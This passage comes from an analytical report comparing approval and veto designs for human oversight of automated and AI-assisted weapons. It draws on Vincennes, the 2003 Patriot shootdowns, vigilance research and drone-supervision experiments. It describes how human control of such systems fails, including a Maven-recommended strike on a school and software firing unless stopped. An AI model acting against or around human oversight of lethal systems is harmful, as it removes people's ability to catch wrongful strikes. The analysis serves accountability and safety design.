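| Minab | The missiles hit a school, and US forces used Maven in the campaign | Maven recommended the site, and overreliance on AI contributed | What the person who approved the strike saw and knew |
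| Chinese ship | CNN published the account | An analyst's AI-assisted report was false and almost led to a boarding | How the AI contributed, and who caught the error |

#### Reports that agree and are wrong

Approvers can receive false evidence even when no AI is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to engage, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

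Three matching reports looked like strong evidence, but their errors may not have been independent. If each source is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in 1,000 cases. If the snipers and gunners all expect to see the enemy because of the same radio intercept, the chance may be much closer to one in ten. Three green ticks on an approval screen can mislead in the same way when they all come from one old image. A reviewer should trace each tick back to its original source and count how many separate sources there are. Ramos thinks software that compares sensor feeds and flags contradictions might have helped him, though he wants a human to keep the decision.

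### Correct data and wrong reports on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook the approaching airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered them to shoot it down.

The ship's equipment recorded the flight correctly. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the data tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily and continuously transmitting a code in Mode III, one of the settings on its identification transmitter. Several of the crew nevertheless reported a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14s. Automation bias can't explain this mistake, because the captain would have had better information from the machine's record than from his crew.

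The way the captain framed the decision also mattered. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that Rogers never received "the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Rogers had to give an affirmative order, yet on Crowe's account he was looking for proof that the aircraft was harmless and fired when none arrived. An operator who reasons like this turns an approval design into something close to a veto design, because he approves the attack unless something stops him. Written rules can counter this habit by specifying what evidence an operator needs before approving, although a crew that expects an attack within minutes may decide that waiting for that evidence is too dangerous.

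A nearby American ship, USS Sides, correctly judged the airliner non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes launched its missiles, but that judgement did not stop the launch. Linking the two ships' assessments, so that a disagreement halted the launch until someone resolved it, might have saved the airliner. It would also have given an attacker more time whenever two crews disagreed about a real threat.

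A simpler remedy is to show the approver the recorded height and identification code beside the crew's reports, and have the software highlight any mismatch. Crowe said that the crew were under severe stress, so a captain must be able to absorb the display during a gun battle.

### Overload and unanswered requests

If an operator receives more approval requests than they can answer in time, some expire, as in the earlier example where the operator reached only three of four missiles. This failure is easy to miss afterwards because expired and refused requests both end with no strike. A reviewer should ask for separate counts of requests that operators refused, requests that expired while someone was examining them, and requests that nobody opened.

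An overloaded operator can keep the number of expired requests low by spending less time on each request, so a low number can be a bad sign. Suppose that 60 requests arrive in ten minutes, that six are wrong, and that a proper review takes 20 seconds. An operator who reviews properly answers 30 and lets the other 30 expire. If a proper review catches 80 per cent of errors, this operator approves fewer than one wrongful strike on average but misses about 27 legitimate ones. An operator who gives every request ten seconds answers all 60 and will probably look more efficient, but if the hurried review catches only 20 per cent of errors, this operator approves about five wrongful strikes.

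An operator can also become absorbed in one puzzling request while others expire. Olson describes "cognitive tunneling", in which people under heavy workload focus on a few prominent cues and ignore the rest. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet were so preoccupied with a burned-out indicator light that they didn't notice the aircraft slowly descending into the Florida Everglades.

Designers can limit how many requests the weapons generate, but then the weapons don't propose some targets they could have. Designers can also pass some requests to a second operator, which creates coordination problems, or put those with the nearest deadline first, which lets the software determine which targets a human ever sees.

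Procurement officers can expect weapon crews under this kind of pressure to ask for a veto design instead. The airline pilots in the survey preferred management by consent (approval) overall, but moved towards management by exception (veto) when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. However, crews are also least able to use a veto when they are busy.

### Blame and "humanwashing"

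In an approval design, the log shows who approved a wrongful strike, but that person may have had no way to know the target was wrong.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. That is reasonable up to a point, since software can't be put on trial, but the phrase covers people with very different powers. The operator may have had twenty seconds to decide, with only a label on a map to go on, while a commander may have decided months earlier how many analysts would keep that map up to date.

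In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", to describe language about human oversight that shows a system in the best possible light and leaves out its drawbacks. They build on Ben Green's 2022 argument that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then "shirk accountability" for the harm. Wilson and colleagues write mainly about civilian systems, and they argue their case without measuring how often this happens.

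They also point out that European data protection law gives people certain rights only when a decision rests "solely on automated processing", so an organisation can avoid the duties that come with those rights by adding a person to the process. US weapons policy creates a similar incentive, since semi-autonomous weapons are usually exempt from senior review. A manufacturer can therefore gain from adding an approval button, however little the operator is able to judge.

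An approval step can produce a clear record of who decided without the operator, or almost anyone else, being held responsible for the result. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew. The Los Angeles Times reported that the investigation faulted one officer, Lustig, for not adequately verifying information he passed to the captain. A memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) directs that an administrative censure be withdrawn, but the released copy doesn't name the person censured.

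Ramos, by contrast, immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Taking responsibility doesn't mean he was careless, since every report he had supported the same conclusion. Before blaming an operator, an investigator should establish whether the available evidence would have exposed the error, whether there was time to examine it, whether anyone had told the operator how often the software was wrong, and whether refusing was a realistic option. If the answer to any of these is no, at least part of the fault lies with whoever created those conditions.

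Before the weapon enters service, a programme can prepare for such an inquiry by naming the people responsible for the target data, the confidence threshold, the staffing and the pace of strikes. It can also save exactly what was on the operator's screen when they approved the strike. These records are of little use to the public if the military keeps the findings to itself, as the Pentagon has so far done with Minab.

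### What approval still provides

An approval step creates a pause before the strike, a record of the decision and a person who can refuse. The best-known refusal took place in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false and did not alert his superiors. He later explained that a real attack would hardly have begun with a handful of missiles. The system didn't take this into account, so he had a reason to doubt it that didn't depend on its data. His case differs from a weapon operator's because he was deciding whether to pass on a warning, and other people would still have had to order a launch.

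The pause for approval has value even if the approver notices nothing, because it gives others time to find the mistake. Preparing to board the Chinese ship took long enough for officials to discover that the intelligence was false. If a system had acted on the report within seconds, a correction an hour later would have come too late.

As targeting software improves, an operator's corrections may lower its overall accuracy. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks, and in cases where the AI was more accurate than the people.

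For weapons, however, overall accuracy is the wrong measure if a wrongful strike is worse than a missed one. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes, 100 of them wrong. Without a human check, 90 per cent of the outcomes are right. An operator who refuses 50 of the wrong strikes and 100 of the legitimate ones lowers that to 85 per cent but halves the number of wrongful strikes. Whether preventing those 50 wrongful strikes justifies missing 100 legitimate ones depends on the targets.

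Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that armed forces built their oversight for human speed and should now redesign it, not abandon it. He describes a British practice in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. Giving two people with different questions a chance to object would add much more than having two people answer the same question from the same screen.

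Refusal also has to be possible in practice. A reviewer can ask a unit for its most recent refusals, the reasons for them, and what happened to the operators who refused. If the unit has no refusals to report, the software may be excellent, or the crew may have learned that refusals are unwelcome. Including a few deliberately wrong proposals in an exercise will help show which explanation is right.

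## How veto designs fail

To stop a wrongful strike in a veto design, the operator has to notice the announcement, work out that the target is wrong, be confident enough to overrule the machine, and send the command in time. An operator who manages each step nine times in ten will still let about a third of wrongful strikes go ahead (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34). The operator also has to know that the weapon is set to fire by itself, and crews have got this wrong.

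### The Patriot friendly-fire events of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the same console can be an approval design or a veto design. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to fight off a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in a sky full of aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and came to rely on it.

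Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire events during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Only one came close to being a failed veto, though people often cite all three as failures of automatic weapons.

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the object's identification transponder and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they launched a missile that killed both airmen in the Tornado.

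On the available evidence, the Patriot crew wrongly approved the launch that shot down the Tornado. The board of inquiry says that the crew launched the missile, and *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) says that the battery was in a mode that required human approval. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic", which seems to conflict with this. Both descriptions could be right if the battery fired automatically only at ballistic missiles.

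The crew had little information. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for one of the coalition aircraft's identification signals. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit displays didn't show. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited. US Central Command found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

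Two days later, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, says that the pilot destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* says only that the aircraft bombed a radar. Nobody was hurt. The pilot made the decision to fire, and the Patriot crew had no strike to approve or veto because their battery launched nothing.

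After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a launch. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but they couldn't fire until a launcher went back to ready. On 2 April a ballistic missile appeared on the system's displays. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The launch came a few seconds after the order, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy. The Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

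Accounts differ on what the system had detected. CNA says that Patriot misidentified the fighter itself as a missile, although an early-warning aircraft was tracking it as friendly. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military investigation also found that two batteries had misidentified the fighter. Hawley and Scharre say that the track was false, probably because of radar interference. In Hawley's version, the interceptor flew towards a missile that didn't exist, switched on its own seeker and found the fighter. The remedy depends on which account is right. Better friend-or-foe signals would help if the software had mislabelled the fighter, but they can't correct a track that belongs to no aircraft.

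| | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery's mode | Approval, according to Scharre | Not established | Automatic against ballistic missiles, with launchers on standby |
| What the crew saw | An anti-radiation missile coming at them, with no friendly reply | Not established | A ballistic missile |
| Time to act | About one minute | Not established | A few seconds once the launchers were ready |
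| What released the missile | The crew's decision to launch | The pilot's decision to fire at the radar | An order meant as preparation |

The F/A-18 case doesn't fit neatly under either design. The battery held fire by default while its launchers were on standby. The director unknowingly reversed that default with an order, and the crew then had a few seconds to veto a launch that nobody had intended.

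In all three cases there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties. If the software had wrongly labelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of its missile alarms would then have been false.

### The operator does not notice

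After the shootings, the general in charge of Patriot training asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when radar operators began missing submarines. In an experiment Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move one step a second around a blank dial for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps at once, which they had to report. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

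People are also more likely to miss an event when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Reliable automation adds to the problem. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software monitored the engines. When the software's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability varied, they caught about 82 per cent. People whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures.

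Researchers still argue about why attention falls. One explanation is that monitoring is tiring, because the watcher has to keep concentrating without reward. Another is that the mind drifts to something more interesting. Expectation also contributes, since a person who has seen nothing for hours has good reason to expect nothing and will need stronger evidence to believe otherwise.

The signals in these tasks were harder to spot than a weapon's announcement should be, since an alarm with a flashing symbol is much more noticeable than a double step on a dial. But alarms lose their effect when there are too many of them. According to *Machine Failing*, the crew of the destroyer USS McCain, which hit a tanker in 2017, ignored alerts because the display was so crowded.

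A reviewer can look for long shifts, operators with other duties, and slow responses to test alerts late in a watch. The obvious remedies are shorter watches and an alarm reserved for strikes. A programme can also insert practice targets so that operators see announcements more often, as long as the weapon can't fire at these targets and operators don't start to dismiss real ones as practice. A stronger measure is to require the operator to acknowledge each announcement before the veto window starts. The weapon then holds fire if nobody has seen the message, but the design loses some of its speed.

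### The operator notices but cannot judge in time

A veto window can be too short for an operator to assess the situation properly, as the time budgets showed. An operator who has been monitoring for hours needs more time than one who has been working on the problem throughout. Hawley describes crews who must scramble to understand the situation before they can decide whether to intervene, and he cites considerable evidence that people who are out of practice are slower to detect and correct faults.

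Accidents in other fields suggest how long it can take to diagnose a fault. When the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began to fail in 1979, the crucial events took 13 seconds. By Scharre's account, the operators took eight minutes to find that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to find that another was stuck open. The Apollo 13 astronauts and ground controllers needed 17 minutes to trace the source of strange instrument readings. Those systems were more complicated than a single target on a screen, but a Patriot operator who suspects a false track must also work out what has gone wrong inside the machine.

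The log gives early warning that a veto window is too short. If the window lasts 20 seconds and most vetoes arrive 17 or 18 seconds in, other operators are probably running out of time. Test teams can also freeze the screen halfway through the window and ask the operator what the target is.

One remedy is a hold button, which pauses the strike for a fixed time without cancelling it. An operator who is unsure can then act on the doubt without having to prove the machine wrong. A hold does little harm when the target is a parked launcher, but against a fast missile it may lead to the loss of the ship, so a crew there needs firing rules settled beforehand. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group behind the five-second minimum, argues that human supervision collapses under realistic pressure, but would still exempt time-critical defensive systems from the minimum.

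### The operator trusts a machine that is usually right

The experiments on automation bias showed people abandoning correct answers when a robot disagreed. A veto operator has another reason to defer, because when a very accurate machine and its operator disagree, the operator will be wrong most of the time.

Suppose software is wrong about one target in 1,000, and the operator misjudges one in 20. Over 1,000 proposed strikes, the operator will disagree with about 51, and vetoing them all would stop about 50 legitimate strikes to prevent one wrongful one. An operator who gets feedback will soon learn not to veto. But if a wrongful strike is more than 50 times as bad as a missed legitimate one, the operator should still veto every strike they disagree with.

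Jensen and Sharp, in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, expect people to become more hesitant to override these systems as they improve. They want armed forces to encourage warranted interventions but also to hold people responsible for interventions that turn out to be unjustified, unless the decision was reasonable at the time. Even with that exception, an operator who can be punished for a bad veto but can blame the machine for a bad strike has a strong reason to do nothing. The rules should protect operators who veto in good faith at least as well as those who decline to veto in good faith.

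Patriot crews had learned to trust their system before the war. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) describes a series of tests in which the software misclassified targets, and says that this information never reached operator training. Army culture instead stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question".

The crews needed to know which objects the software confused and under what conditions, since general advice to be sceptical wouldn't have told them much. For example, a friendly aircraft descending with a dead transponder could look like an anti-radiation missile. The Army has since taught operators how to query the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

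A unit that can't name the errors its software is known to make is probably relying on it too much.

### The operator mistakes the mode

Mode confusion means that an operator misunderstands what the machine will do in its current setting. The F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest example. The tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. In semi-automatic mode, the director's order would only have prepared the launchers.

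The USS McCain had a similar problem, though no weapon was involved. About an hour before the ship collided with a tanker, the captain switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let crew at different stations take over the steering. The crew lost track of which station controlled what, the ship turned sharply into the tanker, and ten sailors died. According to *Machine Failing*, the captain had got used to the backup mode partly because some automated functions were hard to understand, and the backup mode removed built-in safeguards.

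Poor controls make such mistakes more likely. Hawley recalled that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.

The best protection is to make the default visible. Operators have to remember what a label such as "semi-automatic" or "TBM auto" means, so the screen should instead show "will fire at missiles unless stopped." Any command that changes the default should be named clearly, and the console should show the consequence before accepting it. An order to make launchers ready should never be able to work as an order to fire. One way to ensure this is to return the battery to semi-automatic mode whenever its launchers go on standby, so that somebody has to select automatic fire again.

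Physical switches also help. After the McCain collision, crews overwhelmingly told the Navy they preferred mechanical controls to touch screens. A supervisor can also see a switch's setting from across the room.

A test team can check for mode confusion by interrupting a crew without warning and asking what the weapon will do in the next minute if nobody touches anything. The team should ask people at every level that can change the weapon's state, since the order that released the missile in 2003 came from battalion headquarters, while the launchers were with the batteries.

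### Stopping a weapon in flight

Some weapons give the operator another chance to veto an attack after launch. Hawley's diagram of Patriot's decision cycle includes an option to abort the missile in flight. An abort option can lengthen the veto window and let the operator act on information that arrives after launch.

The operator's chance to veto a strike ends well before impact, because the command takes time to arrive and the weapon takes time to turn away or destroy itself. If a drone dives at a truck for 20 seconds, and the command takes one second and the turn takes three, the operator has 16 seconds to decide. The ship's interceptor in the earlier example flies for only 5.6 seconds, so the same one-second delay and even a short manoeuvre leave less than five. If a weapon stops accepting commands once its seeker locks on, the chance to veto ends even earlier.

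An operator also needs a reason to abort, and someone who believes that a missile is falling on friendly troops has every reason not to. The Army board that investigated the F/A-18 shooting recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged a friendly fighter, since their displays had shown a ballistic missile.

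A weapon that turns away from its target has to come down somewhere. If its warhead stays armed, it may kill people where it lands, and if it destroys itself, fragments fall on whatever is below. A weapon with an active seeker might also pick up another object, as the interceptor in Hawley's account did with the F/A-18. Designers can reduce these risks by choosing an empty place before launch for the weapon to go, and by switching off the seeker as soon as the operator aborts. If the strike area has no such place, the reviewer shouldn't give the design much credit for its abort function.

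The option to recall a weapon may tempt crews to launch early and decide later. That can be sensible against a fast missile, but a broken link or a moment's hesitation then ends in a strike. Some weapons can't be recalled at all. Scharre warns that a Harpy already in the air may be impossible to recall.

### One veto and many strikes

A successful veto stops one strike but leaves the fault that caused it in place. Scharre compares a missile fired only with human approval to a fully autonomous drone that uses the same seeker but carries several missiles. If the seeker starts to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the missile's operator can stop firing, but the drone may keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition. Other drones with the same software may make the same error at the same time, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

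If 30 drones share a fault and each proposes a wrongful strike every ten minutes, the operator receives 180 wrongful proposals an hour. Vetoing 80 per cent of them would be impressive, but would still leave 36 wrongful strikes an hour.

An operator can prevent far more wrongful strikes by treating a veto as evidence about the software. Suppose the operator catches four in five wrongful strikes, which is one miss for every four catches. If a second veto for the same reason stops the whole fleet, an average of half a wrongful strike gets through before the stop. The console needs a command that suspends every weapon running the same software, and a rule for when to use it. If the command needs approval from a distant headquarters, it may arrive too late.

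Stopping all automatic fire can leave forces undefended. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Fortunately, no more ballistic missiles came.

A veto can only stop a strike, so it can't correct a fault that makes the weapon miss targets. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software built up while a battery ran continuously, and the system failed to intercept a Scud, leaving its operators no strike to veto. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* recounts that specialists knew of the problem and had written a fix, but didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without a restart.

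### Supervising the system instead of the strike

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that operators should stop trying to override single strikes, because under time pressure they have no more information than the machine and process it less well. In his proposal, operators would instead monitor the whole system and step in when it drifts from its expected behaviour. Commanders and designers would decide beforehand how many missed threats to accept for each wrongful strike.

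Santoro's example is a report that links a white van to a threat. An operator who then sees a white van must rely on clues such as its route and timing. He argues that if those clues are regular enough to guide a person, a designer can build them into the software, and if they aren't, a tired soldier's intuition is a poor substitute. The argument is weaker when the operator has information that the software lacks, such as a phone call from the unit that owns the van.

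Some research supports moving decisions earlier. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan, often after a human decided that someone was a threat. Casualties fell when commanders changed how they planned operations and studied normal civilian activity in advance, with no apparent loss of effectiveness. A 2026 US Army War College monograph also urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what operators can do after activating a weapon.

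Santoro's proposal is no longer a veto in the sense used here, because a supervisor who watches for drift may not learn that a strike was wrong until after studying its result. If the supervisor can still stop single strikes, the weapon remains a veto design with a fleet-wide check added. If not, no human controls the individual attacks, and the supervisor can only shut the weapon off. Such a weapon might still count as operator-supervised under the US definition.

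Drift is also slow to detect from strikes alone. Suppose that 2 per cent of strikes are normally wrongful and that a fault raises this to 10 per cent. A supervisor who stops the system if at least four of 50 strikes are wrongful will raise a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time, but will miss the fault in a quarter of cases. A faulty system will carry out about five wrongful strikes in those 50. These figures also assume that somebody finds out quickly which strikes were wrongful.

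The Patriot campaign was far too small for such statistics, with only 11 launches by US units, two of them at friendly aircraft. But pilots complained that Patriot radars often locked on to them, and a CBS report excerpted in the AI Incident Database describes operators seeing missile targets that sometimes didn't exist. A supervisor who counted these events might have found the problem before anyone fired. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put launchers across the system on standby, but a Patriot still shot down the F/A-18 under that arrangement.

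Newer software makes it harder to tell a fault from good judgement. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), the US Air Force test pilot Greg Search describes flying with an autonomous aircraft that could make correct moves its supervisor didn't expect. When it made an inappropriate turn, he took over. He says no existing guidance teaches operators to tell whether a surprising machine is "smart or broken", and he suggests using simulators to estimate how reliably it performs each task under given conditions. A supervisor watching for drift could then compare the machine's behaviour with those estimates, provided that combat conditions resembled the simulation.

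Watching for drift is worth adding to a veto design, particularly if the supervisor is not the operator who handles individual strikes. It is a poor replacement for the operator's review when they have enough time and independent information to catch a mistake.

### Where automatic fire under supervision makes sense

Hawley has spent much of his career warning about Patriot's automatic mode, but he still thinks saturation attacks by ballistic missiles require it. He describes under-trust as the opposite error from over-trust, since a crew that keeps interrupting a sound system can let missiles through.

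Patriot's record in 2003 supports him. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles hurt anyone in the coalition. The board called the missile defence a substantial success, but it wanted more operator control because future wars would mix missiles and aircraft.

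The case for a veto design is therefore strongest when the targets are objects with nobody on board, move in a way that few harmless things do, and would probably kill people if they were not hit. The surroundings matter as much as the target. Patriot could recognise many ballistic missiles, but it had to do this with thousands of friendly flights overhead.

Phalanx, a shipboard gun, has a narrower task but has still hit a friendly ship. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that draws missiles away. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff. The gun was doing the job it was built for, but the Missouri was in the line of fire and was hit by four rounds. A later Pentagon report on depleted uranium in the Gulf War records the incident because the rounds contained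 that metal.

Another Phalanx accident had a different cause. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target for it. Both crew members survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was clear, so the failure was in human approval. A veto design with an attentive operator might not have prevented it.

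Commanders can reduce both kinds of risk by keeping friendly ships and aircraft out of sectors where automatic fire is on, and by switching it off when they cannot. The British board recommended closer coordination between airspace planners and operations staff. It noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if the planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

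## Test both designs with the same operators

The Patriot shootings differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much the default contributed to them. An experiment can keep the targets, screen and software the same and change only what happens when the operator does not respond. Several experiments with simulated drones come close to this, but their results are weaker than the summaries suggest.

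### The MIT experiment

At MIT, Mitchell and colleagues had 12 people each supervise four simulated armed drones on a mission against air defences. Nine were air force officers or members of an officer training programme. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, everyone flew two half-hour missions, a calm one with seven unexpected events and a busy one with 13. The researchers built four versions of the control station and assigned three people to each:

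| Version | MIT's name | What the screen offered | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | A table of targets and times | The operator |
| Timeline | Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Forecast | Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggested delays | The operator |
| Veto | Super active | The timeline, with up to 30 seconds' notice of each action | The computer, unless the operator stopped it |

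In the manual, timeline and forecast versions, no strike happened if the operator did nothing, but the operator had to arm and fire rather than approve a strike the computer proposed. The most important level to include for someone choosing between approval and veto was true approval, level 5 on the automation scale, but Mitchell and colleagues left it out because they considered it similar to levels 4 and 6.

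The main results were:

| Measure | Result for the veto version | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Time drones spent waiting for attention | Least of the four | 0.022 against manual, 0.053 against forecast, 0.078 against timeline |
| Score in the busy mission | Better than forecast, with no significant difference from manual or timeline | 0.032 against forecast |
| Wrongful strikes | More than timeline or forecast, but manual also did badly | 0.878 across all four |

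A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. By that standard, the veto version clearly beat only the manual version on waiting time, although Mitchell and colleagues describe all three waiting-time differences as significant.

The measure of waiting also favoured the veto version. A drone that was over its target and ready to fire counted as waiting until the operator gave the command. The veto version fired by itself, so it avoided most of this waiting however closely its operator was paying attention.

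The better score in the busy mission is also weak evidence about vetoes. People with the forecast version did badly because its warnings led them to keep asking headquarters to postpone deadlines, and they neglected their drones meanwhile. This suggests that a well-meant display feature can matter more than the default.

The fairest comparison is between the timeline and veto versions, which had almost the same screen and differed mainly in who fired. Their scores did not differ significantly. Mitchell and colleagues thought the timeline version probably offered the best value, because it was the only one without a major drawback.

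The score depends on a judgement about what matters. A wrongful strike subtracted 45 points, the same number that an average correct strike added, so one cancelled out the other. A reviewer who weighs wrongful and correct strikes differently might rank the versions differently.

#### The eight wrongful strikes

Mitchell and colleagues write in their summary that the veto version had more cases in which a drone "erroneously destroyed a friendly target", but their experiment does not show that vetoes cause friendly fire. A wrongful strike meant hitting a target that a message had already removed from the strike list, and there were only eight such strikes across all four versions. Manual control, in which a person had to arm and fire every weapon, had the worst record. The p-value was 0.878, which means that differences at least this large would appear by chance almost nine times in ten if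 the versions were equally safe.

The experiment was too small to detect anything but a very large difference. Three people used each version, and each person nominally had five chances to make this mistake, which gives 15 chances per version. If one version had produced no wrongful strikes, another would have needed five for the difference to be significant on a standard test. Even that calculation treats the 15 chances as independent, although they came from only three people.

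The pace of the mission had a clearer effect. Seven of the eight wrongful strikes happened in the busy mission, a significant difference (p = 0.034).

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a journal article on the same experiment, Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the difference between versions was not significant. But they see signs of automation bias in the veto group and suggest that veto designs may be unsuitable for releasing weapons. They may be right, but eight strikes are too few to establish it, and the Patriot record gives better grounds for the worry.

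The experiment is also poor evidence that a veto leaves operators better informed. Mitchell and colleagues rated the veto group highest for understanding the current situation. They based these ratings partly on how long drones loitered at their targets, but automatic firing shortens that time regardless of what the operator understands. They had also tested understanding with questions during the mission, but dropped those results because the results conflicted with the ratings. The journal article gives the same p-values but attributes them to the questions, so one of the two accounts is probably mistaken.

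When people in the veto group correctly cancelled an arming or firing action, they used the veto box in only five of 13 cases. In the others, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. A test team that counted only uses of the veto box would have missed most of these interventions.

### The Air Force and Embry-Riddle comparisons

An earlier experiment, by Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper in 2002, did include approval, comparing it with veto and manual control. Participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones on preset routes, as McCarley and Wickens describe in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*. They had to find three enemy targets and one friendly one while avoiding enemy fire.

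Cummings and Mitchell report that approval produced the best performance and situational awareness in an experiment by Ruff and colleagues. This is the most direct experimental support for approval, but Cummings and Mitchell point out that Ruff and colleagues did not distinguish between automation of flying, navigation and the mission itself. The advantage may therefore not have come from the decision about a target.

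Ruff and other colleagues followed this up in 2004 with two experiments on judging images and changing routes. In the first, people in the veto condition had 40 seconds to override the software's judgement of an image and 15 seconds to override a new route. The researchers found no consistent difference between approval and veto. McCarley and Wickens note that people often carried out the software's recommendation themselves before the time ran out, especially with two drones instead of four. With that much time, they used the veto design much like an approval design.

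The second experiment therefore compared windows of 15 and 40 seconds for images, and 10 and 15 seconds for routes. The shorter windows raised the workload people reported in the veto condition and worsened their performance on both tasks. In the approval condition, the time limit made little difference to their ratings. People also finished fastest with a veto and a short window, which suggests they were rushing. If a supplier tests a veto design with a comfortable window and then fields it with a short one, the test doesn't measure how operators will perform in the field.

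*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009), a study at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida, compared approval and veto among pilots, air traffic controllers, and people who were neither. It measured their performance, workload and situational awareness on a drone simulator. Neither the design nor the participants' background made a significant difference, and no group did significantly better with one design than with the other. *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) is a journal article reporting the same experiment, so the two papers don't count as separate evidence.

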